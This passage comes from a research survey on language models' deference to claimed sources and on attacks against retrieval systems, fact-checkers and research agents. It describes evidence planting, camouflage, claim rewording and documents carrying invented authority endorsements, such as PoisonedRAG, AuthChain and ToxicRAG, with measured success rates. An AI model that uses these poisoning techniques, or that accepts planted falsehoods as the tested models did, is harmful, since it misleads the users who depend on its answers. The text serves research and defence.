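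The physician's mistakes also made the DeepSeek model more confident. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the possible answers, fell by 0.261 when the physician endorsed a wrong answer. Filtering out low-confidence answers would not reliably catch such errors.

Not every result fits the ranking. Qwen-2.5-14B answered more mathematics questions correctly after a wrong endorsement than with none, regardless of who gave it, so an extra line can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to authority. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that models trained to reason step by step are no safer, but their test is weak evidence for this because they read the probabilities of the answer options directly, without letting the models write out any reasoning. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that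 step-by-step reasoning partly reversed the effect in three small models.

### Deference to sources and agreement with users

Developers already train models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. This training should also reduce deference to sources if the two are the same habit. Kumar and Chopra compared them by having either a verified source or a user claiming expertise endorse the same wrong answer. The source raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the user raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the source raised the rate by 34.5 points, and the user slightly lowered it. The difference was smaller in Qwen3.5, where the user had 85 per cent of the source's effect, and in OLMo-2 the two effects were about equal.

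An earlier experiment, reported in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), had the opposite result. Six older models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, received a passage in the user's message that contradicted a passage from a database. The models tended to follow the user, even when the user was wrong. Training against sycophancy since then may explain part of the difference, but so may the wording. Li and colleagues didn't present the database passage as verified, while Kumar and Chopra described the source as "verified" and the user as only "pretty sure". When Kumar and Chopra rewrote both endorsements as matching labelled fields, the gap between source and user shrank by more than half in all three models they tested, though it did not disappear.

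They also looked for the difference inside the models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Kumar and Chopra averaged a model's activations over many prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer, and subtracted the average for the same questions without an endorsement. The result is a "source direction", the typical change that such an endorsement makes. They scaled it to a length of 1, called it *v*, and removed it from each activation *h* while the model was answering:

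*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

The product *h* · *v* measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. The formula subtracts the part of the activation along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A "user direction" was built in the same way from user endorsements. The table shows how removing each direction changed the share of wrong answers that the models accepted.

| Model | Direction removed | Accepted from a source | Accepted from a user |
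|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 points | +8.4 points |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 points | −16.1 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 points | −37.2 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 points | −33.8 points |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user or source direction mostly affected deference to that speaker. The effects overlapped more in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. But in all three models, removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place, so a model that no longer flatters users may still defer to a misleading source.

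Editing activations could also serve as a defence, but results so far are uneven. Editing with a related direction, built from both correct and incorrect endorsements, cut Qwen3.5's acceptance of wrong source-backed answers from 42.7 to 5.2 per cent. In GPT-OSS acceptance fell only from 59.9 to 44.0 per cent, and in Gemma-4 it hardly changed. Mammen and colleagues subtracted a direction representing the difference between expert and novice writing styles, which brought accuracy back towards normal after a physician's wrong endorsement. But Joswin and colleagues found that an averaged direction had little effect on medical questions. They traced the problem to a late layer, where a high-ranking endorsement overwrites the model's representation of the correct answer.

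Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the edited models could still learn from an accurate source. A model that ignored all sources would get a perfect score on their measure but be useless for looking things up. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so developers building products on closed models cannot use it.

### When deference is rational

When a model cannot check a claim, the source is often the best evidence it has. In the experiment with fictional facts, the source was the only evidence, so it was reasonable to choose a government agency over an anonymous account. A model without source preferences would have had to guess.

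Mammen and colleagues' figures show how much deference can be worth. Let *q* be the share of questions on which a real physician endorses the correct answer. The DeepSeek model's expected accuracy, in per cent, is

54.3 + 38.1*q* − 35.6(1 − *q*).

Deferring to a physician's endorsement raises the model's accuracy if the physician is right more than about 48 per cent of the time. If the physician is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy rises from 54.3 to about 85 per cent. If an attacker writes every endorsement and always backs a wrong answer, the same deference lowers accuracy to 18.7 per cent.

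Some preferences also reflect real expertise. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different publishers' names to research papers with equivalent content. Models chose the papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the topic was health, but only 19 per cent of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences made less sense, as models reacted differently to a publisher's age and to its founding year, which convey the same information. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tested the benefits of favouring authoritative sources on 120 questions with documents of varying authority, and found that filtering the documents by authority greatly improved the accuracy of the answers.

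Accepting an unverified claim that a physician has spoken is therefore a bigger mistake than trusting physicians. Before relying on a label, a model should consider how often such a source is right and how likely the label is to be genuine. It should then compare the result with its confidence in its own answer. Grok-4.20 answered 90.6 per cent of the trivia questions correctly without help. If it were equally sure of every answer, it should switch only for a note that was right more than 90.6 per cent of the time. Models are surer of some answers than of others, so switching on a few difficult questions would be reasonable. Switching away from 87.5 per cent of correct answers makes sense only if a note from an unnamed source is almost always right.

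It can be reasonable for a model to trust the text in its prompt, because that text usually comes from the user or the developer's own software, and neither users nor developers have much reason to lie to the model. This reasoning doesn't apply when the software fills the prompt with pages from the open web, where anyone can label a claim "verified".

Models sometimes defer to a source even when they are able to detect its error. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source reported an impossible statistic, for example a margin of error 50 to 60 times too narrow for the number of customers. When shown only that claim and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time, though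 most missed a subtler flaw in a marketing claim. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible margin only 12 to 29 per cent of the time. After questioning it, they still endorsed the source in about half to three-quarters of cases.

Pradhan and Goley measured each source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matches that source. In one chat, an analyst claimed 49 per cent, while the other sources suggested about 82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's margin suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55 per cent, giving the analyst an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. Across the experiment, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones.

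Telling the models exactly which statistical checks to make did not solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce blanket scepticism, because trust in valid statistics fell as well. For some models, however, the checklist reduced reliance on impossible statistics more than on valid ones. The reductions were 0.22 and 0.04 for GPT-5.4, and 0.39 and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the open-weight models, the checklist increased reliance on both.

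Giving a model a reliable way to check claims outside the conversation may help more than warning it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. When a retrieved record gave a wrong code with nothing to support it, the model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. Marking the record as unchecked did not reduce the errors (15 of 24), but it did cut the model's use of correct records from 11 of 12 trials to 3 of 12. In a separate run, the model could call a tool that looked up the true code. It called the tool in all 144 trials and never adopted a wrong code. However, the task was artificial and the tool was always right, and few questions on the open web can be checked with such a tool.

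### From short notes to real searches

Most of these experiments used a single sentence or a small table. The models did not search, open pages or decide when they had read enough, and they were always given the false claim. The flip rates therefore don't show how often an attack would succeed on a live system, where an attacker would also have to get the page retrieved and accurate pages might contradict it. Forced choices can also exaggerate a source's effect, because they turn a slight leaning into an answer.

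Format alone makes a large difference. When Kumar and Chopra moved the endorsement from a note to a block of text presented as a retrieved document, Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers dropped from 85 to 41 per cent, and GPT-OSS's from 98 to 70 per cent. The endorsement still had a strong effect, but the rates for notes overstate how often a retrieved page would mislead the models.

The best evidence from real searches concerns which options models choose rather than which facts they accept. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. Among results that met the user's requirements equally well, every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas. The study also compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model selected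 just one of the two. Models chose the worse result 68 per cent of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, but 2 per cent of the time when the sites were reversed.

Song and colleagues isolated the effect of a source's name by swapping the sources of equally good results. Depending on the model, models were 9 to 21 points more likely to choose a research paper when it had a favoured source than when it had a disfavoured one. For products, the difference reached 65 points. Models seem to use the source to infer missing information. When a product page gave no price, some explained their choice by the retailer's reputation for low prices, and adding the same acceptable price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested.

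Such habits can come from accurate training data. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which one invented shop had the better product 80 per cent of the time. When the two products were equally good, the trained models still chose that shop's product 70 to 75 per cent of the time. They had learned a true fact about the shop but applied it where it didn't help. None of these tests had the models judge whether a page was true, so a false claim may benefit less from appearing on a favoured site than a product does.

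The preferences are also hard to remove. Khan and colleagues told models to disregard the source when choosing news stories, with little success. The preferences depend partly on how a source's name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 per cent of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53 per cent under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor with a similar name could therefore benefit.

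## Attacks on automated fact-checkers

Changing a fact-checker's verdict can earn an attacker money or votes. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) describes someone who invents a story that an earthquake was artificial, rewords it until an automated fact-checker happens to rate it true, and then posts the verdict as an endorsement. Other attackers want the system to refute a true report.

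### Three classes of attack

In a 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues counted 53 published attacks on fact-checkers. Of these, 38 alter the claim, 13 alter the evidence, and two build misleading pairs of claims and evidence. To see the difference, imagine that a Harwick Bridge opened in 1937 and someone falsely claims it opened in 1932.

An attacker who alters the claim rewords it without changing its meaning. "Harwick's old river crossing took its first traffic in the year Roosevelt first won the presidency" is the same false claim, but a search for those words may miss the page that gives the opening date, and the system then bases its verdict on whatever else it found. In one of the surveyed attacks, researchers rephrased claims in conversational language, and the share of relevant pages that a retriever found fell from 90 to 72.2 per cent. Other rewordings don't affect the search but mislead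 the model when it reaches a verdict.

An attacker can alter the evidence instead of the claim. They might publish a local history page that gives a false opening year for a bridge, such as 1932. The search works as designed and finds this closely matching page, but the fact-checker reaches the wrong verdict. Or they might edit the date out of the bridge's encyclopedia entry, so that the search no longer finds the correct year there.

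Misleading pairs of claims and evidence exploit patterns that a model learned in training. Much of this research uses FEVER, a dataset of more than 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia. Annotators produced many of the false claims by altering true ones, for example by negating them, so phrases such as "did not" became a sign of falsehood. If the claim "The Harwick Bridge did not open in 1932" is paired with a page that says it opened in 1937, the evidence supports the claim, but a model that relies on the phrase answers "refuted" despite having the right evidence. Researchers built a set of such pairs in which each claim appears with supporting evidence in one pair and refuting evidence in another, so a model that ignored the evidence would get half of them right. On this set, the accuracy of existing fact-checkers fell by more than 20 points, to below 60 per cent.

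These pairs are mainly a diagnostic test, because an attacker can't normally give evidence directly to a live fact-checker. Rewording a claim is a real threat, but it doesn't require a misleading source. Only the attacks on evidence require one, and they are among the least defended. Liu and colleagues found defences against 13 of the 53 attacks overall, but against only two of the 13 that target evidence.

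### Hiding evidence and planting it

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) was the first systematic study of evidence manipulation. Du, Bosselut and Manning had earlier tested the effect of adding machine-written articles. *Fact-Saboteurs* broadened this work by distinguishing two aims. Camouflaging hides the evidence a fact-checker needs, while planting introduces evidence for the wrong verdict. Both have precedents on Wikipedia, where people have deleted mentions of political scandals and changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

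Their taxonomy classifies an attack by its aim and by three further dimensions:

- The constraints on the attacker. Some can replace existing text and others can only add to it, and some must preserve most of the original content to avoid notice.
- The attacker's capabilities, meaning the software needed to prepare the attack, such as a text generator or a copy of a fact-checking model.
- The attacker's knowledge of the target's retriever, its verdict model and the data behind them.

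The attacks were tested on FEVER, mainly against a fact-checker called KGAT. KGAT predates today's chatbots and uses a small language model to pick the five most relevant sentences from Wikipedia. A second network compares those sentences with one another and with the claim, then gives the verdict. Each attack changed or added at most five sentences per claim. In the planting attacks, software wrote several versions of the planted text and kept those that most strongly supported the claim. The table shows the share of claims that KGAT labelled correctly.

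| Attack | True claims | False claims | Claims without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Camouflage: swap letters for look-alike characters | 39.6% | 50.3% | – |
| Camouflage: paraphrase the evidence without the key detail | 51.0% | 54.3% | – |
| Camouflage: substitute new text on the same topic | 29.9% | 46.8% | – |
| Planting: rewrite the evidence to agree with the claim | – | 38.4% | – |
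| Planting: write new supporting sentences | – | 42.0% | 32.2% |

The two aims lead to different errors. When look-alike characters changed a verdict, it became "not enough information" about 84 per cent of the time. Planted evidence rarely had this effect and instead led fact-checkers to label false claims as supported. With rewritten evidence, KGAT missed at least 46 per cent of the false claims it had previously caught.

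Camouflage and planting also need different access. Camouflage worked only when the attacker could replace the original text. When the altered sentences appeared alongside the originals, KGAT still labelled 88.3 per cent of true claims correctly. Planting worked almost equally well whether or not the original text remained. In a version without the selection step, accuracy on false claims was 49.2 per cent when the rewritten evidence replaced the original and 51.2 per cent when both were present. Adding just one sentence could lower that accuracy to 44 per cent.

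The attacker didn't need inside knowledge either. Attacks worked almost as well when prepared with a separately trained retriever instead of KGAT's own, or with a tenth of the training data. Rewording the claim afterwards did not reliably protect against them.

Planting evidence was much less effective against true claims. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote false counterclaims to 150 of them and generated evidence for the counterclaims. KGAT often kept its "supported" verdict even when sentences contradicting the claim outnumbered those in favour. The researchers suggest that the model looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and largely ignores the rest. If so, this would also explain why a single planted sentence can lead KGAT to label a false claim "supported".

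Source credibility played no part in these attacks, because FEVER treats Wikipedia as one reasonably trustworthy source and so gives a planted sentence the same standing as a genuine one. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend that fact-checkers use independent sources and consider who published the evidence, as journalists do.

### Fact-checkers built on language models

Larger language models have not solved the problem. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, survey the newer attacks and conclude that improving the model alone is not enough, because attackers can also target the search, the stored documents and the steps that link them.

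The planted text now has to compete with good evidence, and the model judging it is much more capable. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 language models and 100 claims from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, science, health and climate. The attack software drafted a false passage, tried it on a stand-in fact-checker alongside genuine evidence, and revised it until the verdict changed. Only complete reversals between "supported" and "refuted" counted as successes.

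When GPT-4o received ten passages, one planted passage per claim reversed an average of 38 per cent of verdicts, and five reversed 68 per cent. A single passage instructing the model to give the wrong verdict reversed only about 14 per cent. Five planted passages among ten succeeded 65 per cent of the time against commercial models, 67 per cent against models trained to reason and 80 per cent against open-weight models. The paper's higher figures of 84 to 90 per cent come from tests with only five passages, where the planted ones could displace all the honest evidence.

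Some newer systems split a claim into smaller questions and research each one separately. This gives partial protection, because a planted page about the whole claim may not answer any of the smaller questions. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two such systems, DEFAME and InFact, with a simple one that searches for the claim as written. All three used GPT-4o mini. When planted items equalled 8 per cent of the honest evidence, the older PoisonedRAG attack reversed 57.4 per cent of the simple system's verdicts, 42.4 per cent of DEFAME's and 45.3 per cent of InFact's.

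He and colleagues then designed an attack for systems of this kind. It divides the claim into likely sub-questions and plants evidence for each. The attacker first submits the claim and reads the fact-checker's explanation to learn which facts decided the verdict, then writes evidence that contradicts them. With planted items equal to only 1 per cent of the honest evidence, or about eight per claim, the attack reversed 42.4 per cent of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0 per cent of InFact's. The rate for InFact fell to 33.6 per cent when the attacker spread the planted items evenly across the sub-questions instead of concentrating them on those most prominent in the explanation. Withholding explanations to weaken the attack would also make verdicts harder for honest readers to check.

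Planted items made up only about a quarter of the evidence that InFact retrieved in the 1 per cent test. An attacker therefore doesn't need to outnumber the honest sources if the planted evidence bears on the questions that matter most.

### Attacking through the claim alone

In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three fact-checkers that use a language model to search the open web: HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. They changed the claim and left the evidence untouched.

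The attack uses several software agents. One rewrites the claim to disrupt the search, distract the model's reasoning, or turn a simple fact into one that takes several steps to work out. A stand-in fact-checker then judges the new version. Other agents check whether the verdict has changed and whether the claim still means the same thing, and a planner decides whether to refine the wording, try another approach or stop. The attacker never sees the target's inner workings and relies on wordings that fool the stand-in also fooling other systems.

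The test used 1,642 real claims, split almost evenly between true and false. For comparison, Ou and colleagues also tried four simpler attacks that misspell words or replace characters. The table gives each system's accuracy.

| System | Original claims | Most damaging simple attack | DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% |

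Random guessing would get about half of these claims right, so the attack left LEMMA and DEFAME almost unable to tell true claims from false ones.

A changed verdict is an error only if the rewritten claim keeps its original meaning. When the researchers switched off the agent that guards against changes in meaning, the attack altered 43.3 per cent of the stand-in's verdicts, but only 23.1 per cent of attempts passed the final validity check. With the agent on, the figures were 42.1 and 36.6 per cent. The final check was looser than the one used during rewriting, and people reviewed the doubtful cases, so the result depends partly on their judgement of what counts as the same claim.

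The other reason is that the original accuracy may have depended partly on finding published fact-checks. Ou and colleagues note that the stand-in, which was right about 90.5 per cent of the original claims, could often find a fact-check that contained the claim and its verdict. Rewording the claim makes such an article harder to find, so some of the stand-in's fall to 57.4 per cent may reflect the loss of a ready-made answer. The same may be true of the three targets. If no one has checked a claim yet, there is no such article to find.

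Someone spreading a rumour also needs wording that appeals to people. Ou and colleagues had human reviewers assess whether the claims remained readable, but a readable sentence full of qualifications and indirect references may still spread less well than a blunt one. Appeal matters less to the attacker in Yajima and colleagues' scenario, who mainly wants a favourable verdict to display.

### How much control attackers have over evidence

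Ou and colleagues chose to attack the claim, which anyone can write, because they consider attacks on evidence unrealistic. They argue that such attacks usually require tampering with a curated database, a search index or a set of test documents. A live fact-checker gathers its evidence from the open web while it runs, and few attackers control what it will find there.

He and colleagues defend the opposite assumption. They tested their attack on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims whose evidence came from Google searches. That evidence spans 397,491 sources, including platforms where the public can post. An attacker can try to influence a system that draws on such sources by publishing something there, and earlier research had shown that poisoning public pages such as Wikipedia's is practical.

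The objection is strongest against camouflage. Abdelnabi and Fritz's results show that hiding evidence works only if the attacker can change the original, and hardly anyone can edit a newspaper's archive or a government website. Wikipedia is an exception, though its editors may reverse the change. Planting evidence requires only a new page, so it is easier on the open web than in a private database that accepts no outside contributions.

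But publishing a page doesn't ensure that a fact-checker will find it. He and colleagues inserted their planted items directly into a stored collection that held about 823 honest items per claim. Their success rates, like those of Chen and colleagues, therefore don't account for the difficulty of getting a page into the search results. The figure of 397,491 sources also doesn't measure how many accept public contributions or how often those pages decide a verdict. The reply shows that attackers have a way to reach fact-checkers, but not how often it would work.

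Someone who plans to start a rumour can improve their chances of deceiving a fact-checker by publishing the supporting pages first, while little honest material on the subject exists to compete with them. They can also word the rumour to closely match those pages, since a claim's wording shapes the searches a fact-checker runs. Wei and colleagues treat rewording that redirects a search as a way of manipulating evidence. Neither Ou and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested a combined attack, which would be more realistic than either study's version because it uses only things that the person behind a rumour controls.

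### Fact-checkers that take account of the source

Descriptions of the field suggest that few automated fact-checkers explicitly use source credibility, though there seems to be no published count. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) reports that early datasets took all their evidence from a single source, usually Wikipedia, and assumed it was trustworthy. Later systems search the web, but often accept what they find at face value or treat a high search ranking as a sign of credibility. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* that standard systems treat all retrieved documents as equally valid. They knew of only one earlier test of whether information about sources improves verdicts, and it covered 20 claims.

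Some systems, such as ClaimCheck, ask the language model to judge reliability. Others neglect it, even though methods were available by 2015, when researchers were estimating the credibility of news sources from their records.

The attacks on evidence are limited in what they can show about credibility. In He and colleagues' tests, the systems selected stored evidence by its similarity to their search queries, regardless of who had published it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test signals such as source, publisher and date. The high success rates are good evidence that language models accept relevant text, but not that the attackers exploited a reputation. A source named in the text itself may still influence the models, and one of Wu and colleagues' sample passages attributes its false story to Reuters.

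Ge and colleagues measured what happens when a fact-checker does use source ratings. They turned real claims into yes-or-no questions, collected the top ten Google results for each, and kept the questions on which the pages disagreed. People confirmed the disagreement for 287 questions. The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that reviews news outlets. The researchers used them in three ways: to remove pages from unreliable sources, to adjust the ranking of passages, or to give the language model a description of each source. For the ranking, they used the formula

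score = relevance + β × credibility,

where β sets how much credibility matters.

The correct answer was "no" for 236 of the 287 questions, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 82 per cent of the time. The table therefore uses macro-F1, which weights performance on "yes" and "no" questions equally. A perfect score is 100.

| Use of source ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
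| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove pages from unreliable sources | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describe each source to the model | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Describing the sources helped all three models by less than three points, which could be due to chance because there were only 51 "yes" questions. Adding credibility to the ranking made all three worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a reputable source may not contain the passage that settles the question, so a ranking that favours reputation can push out more useful evidence. They also suspect that reducing a detailed description to a single number loses information the model could have used.

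Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30 per cent of the misleading sources in this test as unreliable, even though none of the misleading pages came from an attacker trying to evade the ratings. A filter based on its ratings would have let most of the sources through.

For an attacker, a source check adds an obstacle and a reward. Planted evidence must now pass the check, but evidence that passes counts for more than it did before. Suppose that planted evidence reverses 46 per cent of verdicts when the system ignores sources, as it did for InFact. Suppose also that a new check stops the planted evidence in 70 per cent of attacks, and that in the remaining 30 per cent the extra weight raises the success rate to 90 per cent. The attacker's overall success rate is then

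0.30 × 0.90 = 27 per cent,

which is a clear improvement for the defender. But if the attacker posts on well-rated sites and gets past the check in 60 per cent of attacks, the overall rate is 54 per cent, and the system is easier to fool than it was without the check. With these numbers, the check helps only if it stops at least 49 per cent of attacks.

Credibility weights also make camouflage more useful to attackers. Suppose one specialist source, right 95 per cent of the time, refutes a claim that four ordinary pages, each right 60 per cent of the time, repeat independently. Under the log-odds rule, the specialist outweighs the four pages by 2.94 to 1.62. An attacker who can remove the key sentence from the specialist's page can reverse the verdict with that one edit, and can use the ratings to identify which page to target. Rewording the claim could have the same effect without any editing,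 if it kept the specialist's page out of the search results.

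## Documents written to look authoritative

An attacker can get a high credibility score by writing a document that resembles the ones a system already trusts. The attacker needs somewhere to publish it, but not access to a respected site. In the earliest experiments, attackers relied on making documents relevant and supplying many of them, because the systems ignored who had published a document. Signs of authority became important once researchers limited the attacker to a single document that had to compete with honest ones.

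### Being found and being believed

A poisoned document works only if the system retrieves it and relies on it, so the attack software in *PoisonedRAG* builds each document from two parts. The first closely matches the question, so the retriever ranks the document highly. The second is a short passage supporting the false answer. A language model writes this passage, and the software checks that a model reading it alone gives the false answer.

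The attack works best when a planted document contains both the matching text and the false passages. In the test where complete documents succeeded 97 per cent of the time, those with only the matching text succeeded on 3 per cent of questions, even though the system retrieved all of them. Documents with only the false passages succeeded on 69 per cent, because fewer than half of them reached the model.

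The attack's success rate ranged from 88 to 99 per cent across three datasets and eight models, but the set-up favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five documents per question and the system retrieved only five, so the model saw almost nothing else. When the system retrieved 50 documents, the success rate on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, fell from 99 to 41 per cent.

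Retrieving more documents dilutes an attack that already fills the results, but it can also bring in a poisoned document that would otherwise have ranked too low to be included. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared 432 RAG configurations in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. Raising the number of retrieved passages from two to five increased the chance of retrieving a poisoned one by about 9 percentage points.

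### One document instead of five

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called AuthChain that plants only one document per question. That document must overcome language models' tendency to favor answers that several documents repeat and answers that fit what the models learned in training.

AuthChain's software identifies what the question asks for and which people, places or events it connects. It then writes a passage that links all of them to the false answer, and a language model checks that no link is missing. Honest documents on a complicated question may each cover only one link, so the planted passage can look more complete than any of them. The software also adds statements that a suitable institution has recently confirmed the false answer. The recent date is meant to make what the model answering the question learned in training seem out of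 date.

Chang and colleagues tested the attack on 300 questions and six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, with five documents retrieved per question. They compared it with single-document versions of PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG, which hides a command in the document. They also tried two defences. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support an answer, and AstuteRAG has it compare the documents with its own knowledge. The table shows average attack success rates.

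| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | 82.1% | 42.1% | 33.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 53.5% | 31.1% | 10.6% |
| HijackRAG | 45.2% | 32.0% | 14.2% |

AstuteRAG, a defence that relies on the model's own knowledge, prevented about 80 per cent of PoisonedRAG's successful attacks but only 60 per cent of AuthChain's. Such a defence is weaker against a document designed to make that knowledge seem outdated.

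When used alone, the evidence chain and the authority statements each succeeded about 64 per cent of the time. The system retrieved documents with only authority statements less often, but was more likely to give the attacker's answer once it had them. On two of the three datasets, it retrieved them for 65 to 68 per cent of questions, compared with 89 to 93 per cent for documents with only the chain. Assuming the model gave the attacker's answer only when it had the planted document, the authority statements worked about 85 per cent of the time once retrieved, and the chain about 65 per cent.

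In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents. They replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a false one, then added authority statements to make a second version. The table shows how often models gave the false answer when half or three-quarters of the documents they received were correct.

| Model | Half correct: plain | Half correct: with authority | Three-quarters correct: plain | Three-quarters correct: with authority |
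|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 55.4% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

When correct documents outnumbered false ones three to one, GPT-4o almost never accepted a plain falsehood, but it accepted nearly half of the falsehoods that came with an invented endorsement from an authority. Such endorsements can therefore cancel much of the protection of having several correct sources. Some of the effect may come from repetition, because the endorsements also restate the false answer.

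*ToxicRAG* goes further by inventing a consensus inside one document. The text acknowledges the established answer, describes fictitious events that overturned it, and reports that several authorities now agree on the new one. This attack succeeded 61 to 91 per cent of the time against four small models, 1 to 11 percentage points more often than AuthChain in the same study. Asking for 25 authorities instead of five made little difference. However, the test made it easy for planted documents to be retrieved, since the database for one dataset held 100 of them and fewer than 130 honest documents.

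### Misleading documents in a research agent's results

Research agents run many searches and compare what they find, so they might resist a single bad document. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* using MisKnow-Agent, software that writes misleading documents for research tasks. The software chose a specific false conclusion for each of 100 tasks from an existing benchmark, and people then checked these conclusions against authoritative records. For a task about how to model the electric field around a catalyst, the false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a new feature that solved the problem, although no such feature exists.

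The software wrote documents supporting each conclusion at three levels of authority and in four styles: research paper, news article, blog and social media post. Only the publisher's name and web address signalled the level of authority. A high-authority document might come from an invented centre at a famous university and a low-authority one from an enthusiasts' forum, but the quality of the writing was meant to be the same at every level. With five publishers at each level, there could be 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 remained after checks.

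Zhu and colleagues added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models. They counted a success only when the final report endorsed the false conclusion, not when it merely mentioned or refuted it. No report endorsed the conclusion without misleading documents, but an average of 54.7 per cent did after one was added. Adding more documents raised the rate only slightly. It peaked at 61.0 per cent with three and was 58.3 per cent with five.

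The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left its web search on. The table shows how often the agents adopted the false conclusion in their reports when they had access to up to three misleading documents.

| Style and authority of documents | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
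|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

Naming a less prestigious publisher reduced the attack's effect on the open-source agents by only about a quarter, so most of its success did not depend on a prestigious name. Gemini, by contrast, rejected most low-authority papers. It was also harder to persuade with a single document, which succeeded 27 per cent of the time.

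Style mattered more than the publisher's standing for the open-source agents, with a gap of 23.5 points between papers and posts. The papers also contained much more detail than the posts, so this gap doesn't show that academic formatting alone is persuasive. Prestige also doesn't easily explain why blogs did better than news articles, since language models rank newspapers above individuals when they choose between conflicting facts. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found a similar pattern in seven models. Adding a real or invented citation to a claim led to more false answers, but the prestige of the cited publication had a negligible effect.

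As in PoisonedRAG, success depends on being found and being believed, and Zhu and colleagues measured the two separately. The overall adoption rate is

share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a misleading document × share of those in which it adopted the conclusion.

| Agent and model | Retrieved | Adopted once retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
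| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |

WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro looks fairly resistant overall, mainly because it found the documents less often. Once it found one, it was among the easiest to mislead, so a better search method could make it more vulnerable. A more capable model was not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three models on a general index of ability, yet it was misled most often overall on WebThinker.

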